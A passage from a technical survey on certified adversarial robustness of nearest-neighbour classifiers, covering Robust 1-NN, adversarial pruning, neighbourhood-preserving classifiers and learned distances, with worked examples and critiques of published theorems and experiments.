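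### The constant in Theorem 4.2

Theorem 4.2 of Wang and colleagues guarantees a radius for Robust 1-NN at inputs x that satisfy two conditions for some τ > 0:

- x lies in the (r + τ)-robust (p, Δ)-strict interior, where p is slightly more than k/n.
- The ball B(x, τ) holds a share of at least (2C₀/n)(d log n + log(1/δ)) of the data, where C₀ is a constant.

The second condition restricts the guarantee to the dense part of the interior. If we take C₀ = 1 for illustration, with δ = 0.05 and 10,000 points uniform on the unit square, the ball must hold about 0.43% of the data, so τ must be at least 0.037. With the same number of points in a ten-dimensional cube, τ must be at least about 0.61.

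As printed, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, Robust 1-NN has a robustness radius of at least r − 2τ at all these inputs, but this constant is wrong.

Most of the proof is sound. The density condition ensures that some training point *a* with the Bayes label lies within τ of *x*. Since *x* is in the (*r* + τ)-robust interior, *a* is in the *r*-robust interior. The training points within *r* of *a* then get the correct confident label, so the algorithm protects *a*, and every kept point with the other label is more than *r* from *a*.

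The last step considers only altered inputs x′ within τ of x. Such an x′ is within 2τ of a and more than r − 2τ from the other class. But r − 2τ is a distance from x′ to training points, and the proof treats it as the distance that x can safely move. If x moves by δ′, it ends up within τ + δ′ of a and more than r − τ − δ′ from the other class. The label is safe as long as the first distance is no larger than the second, which gives

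ρ(f, x) ≥ r/2 − τ.

The printed bound can fail. For example, suppose the label switches without noise from 1 to 0 at 0.5, and the data are twice as dense above 0.5 as below. With r = 0.1, the algorithm must open a gap of 0.1 near the boundary by deleting as few points as possible, so it removes the 1s between 0.4 and 0.5 and keeps all the 0s. The rule then switches at 0.45, so its radius at 0.39 is 0.06. With τ = 0.005 and enough data, the theorem applies at 0.39 and the printed bound is 0.09, while the corrected bound is 0.045.

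The Bayes classifier has a radius of 0.11 at the same input. So Robust 1-NN doesn't always recover the radius of the Bayes classifier, even with unlimited data. Running it with 2r in place of r restores a guaranteed radius of r − τ, but only in the (2r + τ)-robust interior. For r = 0.1 in the running example, this interior approaches 60% of the data, compared with the 80% where the Bayes classifier has radius 0.1.

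The proof also has a smaller gap. If η is only just above 1/2 + Δ around a training point, the point's average will often fall below 1/2 + Δ by chance, and the point will get no confident label. Requiring a margin of 2Δ in the interior closes this gap.

### Adversarial pruning

Yang and colleagues' method, adversarial pruning, keeps the largest subset of the training data in which differently labelled points are at least 2r apart. No point is exempt from removal. We can then train any nonparametric classifier on this subset.

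To find the subset, we draw a conflict graph. Each training point is a node, and an edge joins two points if they have different labels and are too close together. Deleting the fewest points that leave no edges is the minimum vertex cover problem. For example, take seven points on a line and a separation distance of 0.2:

- label 0 at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.42
- label 1 at 0.25, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90

The 1 at 0.25 conflicts with all three 0s, and the 0 at 0.42 also conflicts with the 1s at 0.55 and 0.60. Deleting the points at 0.25 and 0.42 removes every conflict. Before pruning, 1-NN has a robustness radius of 0.025 at 0.30, because its predicted label changes halfway to 0.25. After pruning, the label changes at 0.425, halfway to 0.55, so the radius is 0.125.

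At least two deletions are necessary, because the pairs (0.10, 0.25) and (0.42, 0.55) are both in conflict and share no point. A set of conflicting pairs that share no point is called a matching. We have to delete at least one point from each pair, so the number of deletions is at least the size of the largest matching. With two classes, every edge runs from one class to the other, and the minimum number of deletions equals this size by Kőnig's theorem. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds the largest matching in time of order m√n for n points and m edges, and we can derive the points to delete from it. The graph has few edges when only a small part of the data is in conflict, but up to n²/4 when the classes overlap completely.

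With three or more classes, finding the largest subset is NP-hard. One greedy method repeatedly picks any remaining edge and deletes both ends, which removes at most twice as many points as necessary. In the example, it might delete 0.10, 0.25, 0.42 and 0.55. The kept points are still separated, so their guarantee still holds, but the classifier has less data to learn from.

The conflict graph also limits what any classifier can achieve on a dataset. If two differently labelled points are less than 2r apart, no classifier can label both correctly with a radius of r. The largest separated subset is therefore the largest subset on which a classifier can be astute. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses the optimal transport of one class's distribution onto the other's to calculate the lowest possible error under attack. *Lower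 Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) derives the limit from a conflict graph with two classes.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more classes, where a classifier that picks labels at random can do better than a fixed one. Suppose three equally likely points from different classes form a triangle with sides of length 1, and the attacker can move each by 0.55. Any two of them can reach a common location, but all three cannot. A fixed classifier can protect only one of the three points, but a random one can choose with equal probability between the two classes whose points could have reached a location, and so be right half the time. Linear programming finds the best random classifier, although the number of constraints can become very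 large because groups of three or more points also matter.

In practice, the larger groups seem to matter little for small attacks. For CIFAR-10 photographs and a Euclidean attack of size 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million quadruples, but adding them didn't change the computed limit. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) also found that they could leave out the larger groups without harm.

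In an early experiment on three CIFAR-10 classes, Dai and colleagues found an attack size at which the best possible error was close to zero but an adversarially trained network still had an error of about 0.6. Conflicts between nearby images of different classes therefore explain little of the network's error. Calculations of the best possible error apply only to the points in the dataset, and new examples could lie closer together.

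### The most astute classifier

Pruning is a finite-sample version of an ideal classifier that Yang and colleagues call r-optimal. With two labels, choose two sets of inputs S₀ and S₁ at least 2r apart that maximise

∫ (1 − η(x)) dμ(x) over S₀ + ∫ η(x) dμ(x) over S₁.

The sum is the probability that an example falls in one of the sets and has that set's label. The r-optimal classifier outputs 0 at every point less than r from the best S₀ and 1 at every point less than r from the best S₁. Its labels elsewhere don't matter. When r = 0, the sets need no gap between them, and the r-optimal classifier is the Bayes classifier.

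The proof that no classifier has higher astuteness at radius r takes two steps.

1. For any classifier f, let T₀ and T₁ be the sets of points that f labels 0 and 1 with a radius of at least r. If a point in T₀ were less than 2r from a point in T₁, their midpoint would be less than r from both. The classifier would have to give it both labels, which is impossible. So T₀ and T₁ are at least 2r apart. The astuteness of f is the sum above for T₀ and T₁, so it can't exceed the maximum.
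2. The r-optimal classifier has a radius of at least r throughout the best S₀ and S₁, and it gives them the right labels. Its astuteness is therefore at least the maximum.

In the running example, any classifier that predicts both labels has a gap of width 2r where it isn't robust. This gap reduces astuteness least when it is centred at 0.5, where the labels are noisiest, so the Bayes classifier is r-optimal up to r ≈ 0.207. Above that, the constant classifier is better. Adversarial pruning of a large sample matches this pattern. With r = 0.1, it keeps about 64% of the points, which equals the best possible astuteness. With r = 0.25, it keeps only one class, about half the points.

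In the earlier example from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, where the Bayes classifier has astuteness 0 and a constant classifier has 1/2, η is a sine wave:

η(x) = 1/2 + (1/2) sin(4πx/r).

The printed formula omits the factor 1/2 before the sine, so some of its values fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The wave repeats every r/2, so an attacker can always reach the other label, even though the Bayes classifier is right about 82% of the time. The figure of 1/2 is exact if the interval contains a whole number of waves.

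The two pruning methods can differ in the same way, since Robust 1-NN is designed to be robust where the Bayes classifier is. Suppose η is 0.7 between 0.28 and 0.72 and 0.05 elsewhere, with a large sample and a separation distance of 0.2 for both methods. Robust 1-NN protects the 1s between about 0.48 and 0.52, so it has to delete every 0 between 0.28 and 0.72. Adversarial pruning removes fewer points by deleting all the 1s instead, so the classifier becomes constant.

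| Method | Accuracy | Astuteness at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust 1-NN | 76% | 56% |
| Adversarial pruning, then 1-NN | 66% | 66% |

A user who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer Robust 1-NN here.

### What pruning achieves with unlimited data

Yang and colleagues argued that a classifier trained on pruned data should approximate the r-optimal one, but did not prove it. Theorem 18 of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri gives a condition under which a weighted vote does. As in their result for separated data, an attacker must not be able to shift the weight to distant training points. Here the weights come from the pruned data, and the weight an attacker can shift is averaged over the kept points instead of random inputs. If the condition holds, pruning followed by the weighted vote is r-consistent, so its astuteness just below radius r approaches the best possible at r.

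The proof compares the classifier with the r-optimal one on the training sample, then extends the result to the whole distribution.

1. Kept points with different labels are more than 2r apart. If an attacker moves a kept point by r − γ, the other class is still more than r away. By the condition, that class has less than a third of the weight for all but a few kept points. The classifier is therefore correct and robust at nearly every kept point.
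2. No classifier can be astute at radius r on more of the sample than pruning keeps. This includes the r-optimal classifier, whose astuteness on a large sample is close to its true astuteness.
3. Finitely many small balls cover nearly all of the distribution. If the classifier is robust at a training point in a ball of radius γ, it gives the whole ball the same label, with a radius at most 2γ smaller. The share of examples in these balls is about the same in the sample as in the distribution, so high astuteness on the sample carries over to new examples.

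Corollary 19 applies the theorem to k-NN for every distribution, as long as k/n tends to zero. Pruning always keeps at least half the training points, because points of the larger class never conflict with each other, so the ratio of k to the number of kept points also tends to zero.

The corollary allows k = 1 even when the labels are noisy. Without pruning, the radius of 1-NN shrinks to zero under the same noise. Pruning therefore counters label noise, as voting among many neighbors does in ordinary k-NN, but its target is the most astute classifier instead of the Bayes classifier. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and the number of balls in the last step grows exponentially with the dimension.

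### How much the radius grew in experiments

Wang and colleagues tested Robust 1-NN on three datasets in 2018. They compared it with ordinary 1-NN and with two versions of adversarial training, which adds altered copies of the training points with their original labels.

| Dataset | Features | Training points | Result for Robust 1-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 2 | 2,000 | highest accuracy at every attack size |
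| Abalone | 7 | 500 | highest accuracy at every attack size |
| MNIST, ones against sevens | 784 | 2,000 | slightly lower accuracy under small attacks, highest under large ones |

These results are for an attacker who knows the classifier. They are consistent with the theorem, which requires many training points near the input, since MNIST has by far the sparsest data. Under the largest attacks on MNIST, people could no longer tell some of the altered digits apart either.

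The experiments used Δ = 0.45, so a point needed at least 95% agreement among its neighbours to get a confident label. For abalone, the formula gives about 136 neighbours, more than a quarter of the training set. With labels this noisy, the algorithm probably protected few points, and most of the benefit would then come from the pruning itself. The attacks were also heuristic, so the true radii may have been much smaller than those the attacks found.

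Yang and colleagues later measured the exact radius of 1-NN on nine datasets, using the maximum norm and features scaled between 0 and 1. They divided the mean radius after each defence by the mean radius without one. The table gives these ratios for six of the datasets, along with the accuracy of 1-NN before and after adversarial pruning.

| Dataset (features) | Adversarial training | Robust 1-NN | Adversarial pruning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points kept |
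|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (2) | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.78 | 92.0% | 84.0% | 1,144 of 2,000 |
| Fourclass (2) | 0.93 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 100% | 75.0% | 453 of 662 |
| Diabetes (8) | 0.83 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 69.5% | 66.0% | 379 of 568 |
| Cancer (10) | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 473 of 483 |
| MNIST, ones against sevens (25) | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 97.5% | 96.5% | 11,128 of 13,007 |
| Covtype (54) | 0.61 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 72.5% | 68.5% | 1,417 of 2,000 |

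Adversarial pruning increased the mean radius on all nine datasets. It outperformed Robust 1-NN on five and matched it on the other four. Training on the same pruned data also increased the mean radius of 3-NN, decision trees and random forests on every dataset.

Adversarial training reduced the robustness radius of 1-NN on eight of the nine datasets, probably because an altered copy of a training point keeps its original label but often lands among points of the other class. For 1-NN, such a copy acts like a point with a flipped label and creates the close pairs of opposite-class points that pruning removes.

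The separation parameter in these experiments was 0.3. The paper defines the separation distance as twice the parameter, but the experiments must have used the parameter itself as the distance. The largest setting tested was 0.5, and twice that is the full range of a feature. At that distance, pruning could hardly ever have kept points from different classes. Yet in one clothing task with 6,000 images per class, pruning at 0.5 kept 8,139 images, which must have come from more than one class. A separation distance of 0.3 guarantees a radius of 0.15 at the kept points.

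The gains overstate the benefit because these means cover only correctly classified test points. Suppose half of these points have radius 0.05 and half have 0.25, for a mean of 0.15. If a defence causes errors on the first half and changes nothing else, the mean rises to 0.25.

On the diabetes data, a 3-NN rule gave every input the same label after stronger pruning and was right on 66.0% of the test points. The pruned 1-NN rule has the same accuracy, so the largest gain in the table came from a classifier no more accurate than a constant one. On Fourclass, pruning tripled the mean radius, but the pruned rule misclassified a quarter of the test points, all of which 1-NN had labelled correctly before pruning.

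A smaller separation distance can be a better compromise. On the half-moons, a distance of 0.1 raised the mean radius from 0.058 to 0.151 and kept the accuracy at 91.5%. Increasing the distance to 0.3 raised the mean radius only to 0.161 and reduced the accuracy to 84.0%. On the diabetes data, however, a distance of 0.1 did not change the mean radius, so the user must choose the distance for each dataset.

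Astuteness avoids the problem with averages because it counts every misclassified point as a failure. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri measured it exactly on half-moons noisy enough that the classes overlap. They pruned with r = 0.1 and tested at the slightly smaller radius of 0.09, as r-consistency permits. As the training set grew, astuteness approached about 0.8 for 1-NN and 0.7 for the histogram classifier.

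The histogram had reached only 0.5 on the noise-free half-moons. The noise probably helped by spreading the data into cells that would otherwise have been empty, but pruning can't fill the cells that remain empty. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues found that their grid method, ALPHA, had lower error than pruned nearest-neighbour rules under small and moderate attacks, both in simulations and on the tumour data.

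## Should every point be given the same radius?

Pruning uses one separation distance for the whole training set, and astuteness uses one radius r for every input. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) object to using a single value everywhere, because classes may lie close together in one part of the space and far apart in another. A radius that suits the far-apart classes is too large for the close ones, where no classifier can achieve it without mislabelling some inputs. A smaller radius avoids this problem but does not measure the extra protection a classifier could provide where the classes are far apart.

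For example, let the inputs be uniform over three intervals on a line, with no label noise:

- label 1 on [0, 2]
- label 0 on [3, 5]
- label 1 on [11, 13]

The gap from 2 to 3 is 1 wide, and the gap from 5 to 11 is 6 wide. A classifier that switches labels at 2.5 and 8 has 100% astuteness at r = 0.5. So does a classifier that switches at 2.5 and 10.5, although its robustness radius at 11 is only 0.5 instead of 3. At r = 3, the best possible astuteness is 67%. Every input in [0, 2] is less than 6 away from every input in [3, 5], so no classifier can label inputs from both intervals correctly with a radius of 3. The best a classifier can do is fail on only one of these intervals, for example by labelling everything 1.

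### The neighbourhood-preserving classifier

The alternative in the 2021 paper is the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier. It outputs the Bayes label on the support, where data can occur, and everywhere else the label of the nearest point in the support. In the example, its label changes at 2.5 and 8, the midpoints of the two gaps.

Each input x also gets its own region V_x in which the label should stay the same. It replaces the ball of radius r:

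V_x = { x′ : ‖x − x′‖ < distance from x′ to the other class }.

The "other class" here means all points of the support where the Bayes label differs from x's or where η = 1/2. If η(x) = 1/2, V_x contains only x.

If x is at distance D from the other class, V_x contains every point within D/2 of x. It ends at D/2 in the direction of the nearest other-class point but can extend much farther in other directions. For x = 11, for instance, V_x is everything above 8, so an attacker can increase this input by any amount without leaving the region.

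| Input | Distance to the other class | Radius that V_x guarantees | Radius of the neighbourhood-preserving classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

Theorem 4 of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri shows that this protection does not reduce accuracy. The neighbourhood-preserving classifier's astuteness, meaning the probability that it gives an example x the correct label throughout V_x, equals the accuracy of the Bayes classifier. This holds because any x′ in V_x is closer to x than to the other class, so the nearest point of the support has the same Bayes label as x, and the classifier gives x′ that label.

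Theorem 5 is meant to show that no equally accurate classifier can do better everywhere. As printed, it says that no classifier with Bayes accuracy can have a constant label on a region strictly larger than V_x for every input x. That claim is false when data fill the space. In the running example with η(x) = x, V_x at 0.8 contains only points above 0.65, but the Bayes classifier outputs 1 from 0.5 upwards. Its decision regions are strictly larger than V_x at every input. The proof assumes that enlarging V_x would make it overlap the region of some input with the other label, but it might not.

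Suppose the support contains a closest pair of differently labelled points, a distance s apart. Any classifier that labels both correctly must switch labels somewhere on the segment between them, so its radii at the two points add up to at most s. The neighbourhood-preserving classifier has a radius of s/2 at each, so no other classifier that labels both correctly can have a larger radius at both. If the classes touch, s is 0 and every equally accurate classifier has a radius of 0 where they meet.

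This is a weak kind of optimality. In the three-interval example, moving the second switch from 8 to 7.5 adds 0.5 to every radius in [11, 13]. It doesn't reduce any radius in [3, 5], because those inputs are still at least as close to the switch at 2.5 as to the one at 7.5. The neighbourhood-preserving classifier can therefore have smaller radii than a rival on a third of the data without having larger radii anywhere else.

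### How fast k must grow

A finite sample doesn't determine the exact middle of the gap between classes, so the convergence result uses smaller regions. For a number κ below 1, the region V_x^κ contains the points x′ whose distance to x is less than κ times their distance to the other class. If x is at distance D from the other class, this guarantees a radius of κD/(1 + κ), which is a third of D for κ = 0.5 and approaches half of D as κ approaches 1.

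Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a method neighbourhood consistent if its astuteness over these regions approaches the accuracy of the Bayes classifier for every κ below 1 and every distribution with continuous η. They proved that k-NN has this property exactly when k grows faster than log n and slower than n. This lower limit on k is far below the order √(dn log n) in the 2018 theorem.

To see why this growth is enough, suppose an attacker moves an input x with Bayes label 1 to any point x′ in V_x^κ. Then x′ is closer to x than to the other class by at least some fixed amount γ. The ball of radius γ/2 around x holds some share p of the data. If k/n is well below p, the k nearest neighbours of x′ are all closer to it than the other class is, by at least γ/2. Label 1 is therefore more likely at each of them, by some margin Δ.

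The earlier count of all possible votes then implies that if k grows faster than log n, the probability that every vote is correct approaches 1, however small Δ is. Both p and Δ are smaller for inputs near the boundary, but a single pair of values works for all but an arbitrarily small share of inputs. The theorem gives no sample size because p and Δ depend on the unknown distribution.

The running example shows why a fixed multiple of log n isn't enough. At distance a from 0.5, a vote among k neighbours is wrong with probability roughly (1 − 4a²)^(k/2). If k = 5 log n, this probability shrinks more slowly than 1/n wherever a is below about 0.29. The number of votes that share no neighbours grows almost as fast as n, so wrong votes eventually appear in every part of this strip.

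For κ = 0.5, the region of an input at distance a from 0.5 covers all points on the same side whose distance from 0.5 is between 2a/3 and 2a. This region will eventually contain a wrong vote. Raising k to 100 log n narrows the strip to about 0.07 on each side, but no fixed multiple of log n removes it.

In the three-interval example, which has no label noise, 1-NN already approaches the neighbourhood-preserving classifier.

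### Half the distance to the other class

When data fill the space, the regions V_x guarantee a smaller radius than the Bayes radius. At the point 0.8 in the running example, the Bayes classifier has a radius of 0.3, but V_x guarantees 0.15. The limit in the 2018 theorem for k-NN is the full 0.3.

Although the region assigned to each input falls short, the neighbourhood-preserving classifier is the Bayes classifier when data fill the space, and so has the same radii. The regions of other inputs in the same class cover what each region misses. V_x at 0.8 ends at 0.65, but V_x at 0.65 reaches down to 0.575, and V_x at 0.575 reaches lower still. Together, the regions of all inputs with label 1 cover everything above 0.5.

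A neighbourhood-consistent method approaches the full radius because finitely many of these regions cover the interval from just above 0.5 to 0.8, and with enough data the method gives the right label throughout nearly all of them. The same argument works when there are gaps. In the three-interval example, V_x at 0 ends at 1.5, but the regions of the other inputs in [0, 2] extend the protection to 2.5, where the classifier switches labels.

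### The overlaid circles

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested the theory on an artificial dataset whose classes lie on two circles, one inside the other. The large circle has radius 1 and holds 70% of the data. The small one has radius 0.2, and its centre is halfway between the large circle's centre and edge. The distance from a point on the large circle to the small one ranges from 0.3 to 1.3. A fixed radius for every input therefore can't exceed 0.15, while V_x guarantees up to 0.65 at the far side. They also flipped 20% of the labels, so no classifier can have an accuracy above 0.8.

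The two classifiers in the test were kernel rules, in which every training point votes with a weight that decreases with its distance from the input. A bandwidth sets how quickly the weight decreases. With an exponential kernel, the weights of distant points quickly become negligible. With the polynomial kernel 1/(1 + t²), where t is the distance divided by the bandwidth, doubling a distant point's distance reduces its weight to about a quarter. Only the exponential kernel meets the conditions of the paper's theorem for kernel rules.

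The experiment measured astuteness over V_x^κ for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With the exponential kernel, astuteness rose towards 0.8 for all three values as the training set grew, but more slowly for the larger regions. With the polynomial kernel, accuracy appeared to converge but astuteness did not, and it was lower for larger κ. The check at each test point was rigorous because it combined a grid of spacing 0.01 over the region with a bound on how quickly the vote can change between grid points.

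However, each value is an average over only three trials of 20 test points, so a measured astuteness of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05. The experiment can show that the curves head in different directions, but not that they reach a particular limit.

The kernels also had different bandwidths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their shape. With 10,000 training points, the bandwidth is 0.033 for the exponential kernel and 0.0046 for the polynomial one. An input on the large circle then has about 73 training points within one bandwidth for the exponential kernel, but about 10 for the polynomial one. With a fifth of the labels flipped, votes dominated by so few points are often wrong somewhere near the input, which may account for part of the difference in results.

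Another obstacle is that nobody can measure this kind of astuteness directly on real data, such as a set of photographs. Computing V_x requires knowing the support and the Bayes labels, which the experiment's designers knew but which are unknown for real data.

### Related proposals

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, independently arrived at the same ideal classifier but set a different requirement. Their adaptive robust loss counts an example x as a failure if the classifier mislabels x or has a smaller radius there than the ideal classifier. In the three-interval example, this requires a radius of 2.5 at 5, while V_x guarantees only 1.5. But V_x at 5 extends to 8, while a radius of 2.5 reaches only 7.5.

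Requiring a learned classifier to achieve exactly the full radius is too strict. In the running example, if a classifier switches at 0.501 instead of 0.5, every input above 0.501 has a radius 0.001 too small and counts as a failure. A tolerance like κ would fix this.

Chowdhury and Urner also define a version of the loss that can be computed from data. It gives each training point a ball whose radius is a fraction c of the distance to the nearest training point with a different label. For c up to 1/2, balls around points with different labels never overlap. By the triangle bound, the 1-NN rule gives every training point a radius of at least half that distance. Its loss on the training data is therefore zero for these values of c if no two identical inputs have different labels.

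They use the same balls to create extra training data, drawing random points from each ball and giving them the label of its centre. They proved that 1-NN trained on the enlarged dataset still approaches perfect accuracy when c is at most 1/2 and the labels are noise-free. The balls also keep the new points from landing among the other class, as the altered copies in ordinary adversarial training often do. With noisy labels, the radii of the adaptive balls shrink towards zero as n grows, because a flipped label is always nearby.

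In early experiments on six real datasets, neural networks trained with adaptive balls had the lowest or tied-lowest test error on all six, but the lowest adaptive robust loss on only two. The comparison somewhat favoured the adaptive method, because most of the fixed radii (0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2) were very large for features scaled between 0 and 1. The published version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022), states its argument in its title. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* also traces the conflict to the usual definition of robust error, which rewards a model for being too constant around each input.

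Another way to avoid choosing r is to use Voronoi cells. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks against an attacker who could move each training point anywhere in its Voronoi cell. In practice, they limited the attacker using only the ten nearest training points from each of the other classes. The resulting region is close to a version of V_x computed from the training data.

On MNIST, their network did about as well as a standard adversarially trained network for pixel shifts up to 0.3, the size used to train the standard one. At 0.4, their network was 76.3% accurate, compared with 2.6% for the standard one. On CIFAR-10, the two networks had the same average accuracy over all attack sizes, but theirs was less accurate on unaltered photographs. These 2019 results came from heuristic attacks, so the true accuracy under attack may be lower.

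*Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) measures robustness against an attacker that must stay within distance r of a data point and inside its Voronoi cell. The cells don't overlap, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the data at any r. For r below half the smallest distance between two data points, the measure equals the usual one with a fixed radius. As r grows without limit, 1-NN gets a perfect score, and any other classifier with a perfect score must agree with it everywhere except on the boundaries between cells.

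This optimality applies only to the data that define the cells. In the earlier example with 10% flipped labels, 1-NN scores 100% on its own training set, although its average radius is only 0.005 with 1,000 points. The Bayes classifier, which ignores the flipped labels, scores 90%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address generalisation and describe the score as a measure of agreement with 1-NN. Unlike V_x, their cells also end halfway to neighbours of the same class, so they shrink as the dataset grows even when the other class is far away.

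### The case for a fixed radius

A fixed r describes what an attacker can do. Someone who can shift every pixel by 8/255 can do so whether or not another class is nearby. V_x describes what a classifier can protect without losing accuracy, so it excludes attacks that no accurate classifier could withstand. In the three-interval example, the neighbourhood-preserving classifier has perfect astuteness over V_x, but its astuteness can be much lower against a fixed attack size.

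| Attack size r | Astuteness of the neighbourhood-preserving classifier | Best possible astuteness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |

If attacks of size 3 are common, a user may be better off with the r-optimal classifier, which gives up one interval. But that interval holds a third of the data, which is a lot to give up if such attacks are rare.

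A fixed radius adds little to the ordinary error rate when few inputs are that close to a boundary. Chowdhury and Urner proved this using what they call the margin rate, the share of inputs within r of a point that the neighbourhood-preserving classifier labels differently. If the margin rate is at most ε, the most robust classifier at radius r has an ordinary error rate within ε of the Bayes error. In the three-interval example, the margin rate is zero at r = 0.5 and one sixth at r = 1.

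They also showed that the best classifier can change abruptly when r is slightly too large. In the example, the neighbourhood-preserving classifier is among the best up to r = 1.5. Just above that, every best classifier mislabels a third of the data.

Small radii are also fairly safe when data fill the space, according to an earlier bound by Morris and colleagues on the gap between the most robust boundary and the Bayes boundary. For smooth boundaries, the constant in that bound typically grows only in proportion to the dimension d. Their finite-sample version, however, needs on the order of r^(−Cd) training points, with C between 1.5 and 3. For r = 0.1 in ten dimensions, that is at least 10¹⁵ points.

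When the attack size is known, a fixed radius is more useful, and a certificate can check it one input at a time. An adaptive target is more useful when the attack size isn't known in advance, or when the gaps between classes vary so much that any single r would either force the classifier to misclassify one class or demand less robustness than the wide gaps allow.

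## Does the guarantee carry over to kernels, learned distances and deep features?

The Euclidean distance between two raw images is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing. Shifting the subject by a few pixels can change an image more than replacing the subject. Many systems therefore pass an input x through a feature map φ, often a neural network, and look for the training points whose features are closest to φ(x). The earlier bounds then apply to changes in φ(x), but an attacker changes the pixels, and a small change in the pixels may change φ(x) a lot.

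### From a feature radius to an input radius

Suppose features move at most L times as far as inputs:

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The number L is called a Lipschitz constant of φ. Suppose also that the label stays the same as long as φ(x) moves by less than s. If the attacker moves x by less than s/L, the features move by less than s, so the label does not change. Therefore

ρ(f, x) ≥ s/L.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves this for any pair of distances and calls the result "somewhat trivial". The inequality only has to hold between x and the inputs the attacker can reach, so a local value of L is enough.

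For example, suppose the nearest training point of the same class is at distance 2 from φ(x) and the nearest of another class is at distance 5. The triangle bound gives s = 1.5. If L = 1, the certificate in the input space is also 1.5.

An ordinary network has a much larger L. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) measured how much several MNIST networks magnify a tiny change in the most sensitive direction. Over 1,000 test images, the average factor was 26 for an ordinary network and 38 for one trained to cluster each class. L must hold for every input, so it can't be below that average, and the ordinary network's certificate shrinks from 1.5 to at most 0.057. A change of that length, spread evenly over 784 pixels, alters each pixel by about half a brightness step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

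Rescaling the features doesn't help, because dividing them all by ten divides both s and L by ten.

The conversion can also understate the radius badly, because L measures only how much φ stretches distances in its most sensitive direction. Suppose φ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and divides the second by 10, so L = 10. If x coincides with a same-class training point and the only other-class point is 2 away along the second coordinate, the true radius is 1. In feature space the two points are 0.2 apart, so s = 0.1 and the certificate is s/L = 0.01.

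### Learned linear distances

When φ is linear, we can avoid this loss by calculating the radius directly in the input space. Metric learning fits a matrix G to the training data and measures the distance between x and z as ‖G(x − z)‖, usually called a Mahalanobis distance. As with Euclidean distance, the inputs equally far from two training points a and c form a plane. With M = GᵀG, the distance from x to this plane is

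(‖G(x − c)‖² − ‖G(x − a)‖²) / (2‖M(c − a)‖).

In *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived this formula and extended the plane bound for k-NN to learned distances. They also computed the exact radius for 1-NN with the same kind of quadratic program as before.

The three-point example from the Euclidean calculation shows how a learned distance can affect the guarantee. The test point is (0, 0), the same-class points are (0, 1) and (2, −1), and the other-class point is (3, 0).

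| Distance used by 1-NN | Exact radius in the input space | Exact feature radius divided by L |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Horizontal differences count double | 2.30 | 2.12 |
| Vertical differences count double | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Doubling the horizontal differences enlarges the radius because the other class lies to the right of the test point. Doubling the vertical differences moves the nearest same-class point farther away and halves the radius, although the predicted label is correct in all three cases.

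Wang and colleagues found in 2020 that distances learned only for accuracy can be less robust than Euclidean distance. Their method adjusts G to enlarge the plane bound at each training point, excluding that point from its own neighbours. On six datasets it reduced the certified error and the error under attack, and its ordinary error was no higher than that of earlier metric-learning methods. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) adds a similar aim to existing methods, which is to enlarge the ball in which a training point can move before its nearest neighbour has a different label.

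### Distances that change from place to place

A single matrix measures distance the same way everywhere in the input space, but a feature that separates the classes in one region may be irrelevant in another. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (Touza, 2026) therefore gives each input x its own matrix M(x). An attacker who moves x also changes the distance that the classifier uses.

Touza proved that if x moves by δ, within a ball that contains the data, its distance to any training point changes by at most κ‖δ‖. The 1-NN label at x is therefore unchanged whenever

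2κ‖δ‖ < (distance to the nearest other-class point) − (distance to the nearest same-class point).

This is the triangle bound with κ in place of L. One part of κ limits how much M(x) can stretch a distance, and the other limits how quickly M(x) can change.

With the default settings, the second part is about 4,800ϱ²/τ, which makes the certificate almost useless. Here ϱ is the radius of the ball that contains the data. The method interpolates M(x) between four reference points, and τ is the median squared distance from a training point to the nearest of them. Since τ can't exceed 4ϱ², κ is above 1,200 on every dataset. A gap of 2 between the two distances then certifies less than a thousandth of a feature's standard deviation. However, κ has to hold for every matrix that the method could have learned, so a constant calculated for the trained matrices might be much smaller.

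The experiments don't suggest a gain in robustness either. On thirteen datasets, adding random noise with half the standard deviation of each feature reduced accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points with learned distances and 3.8 with Euclidean distance. Touza attributes this to training, which favours distances under which one neighbour dominates, so the procedure usually selects k = 1.

### Prototypes and perceptual distance

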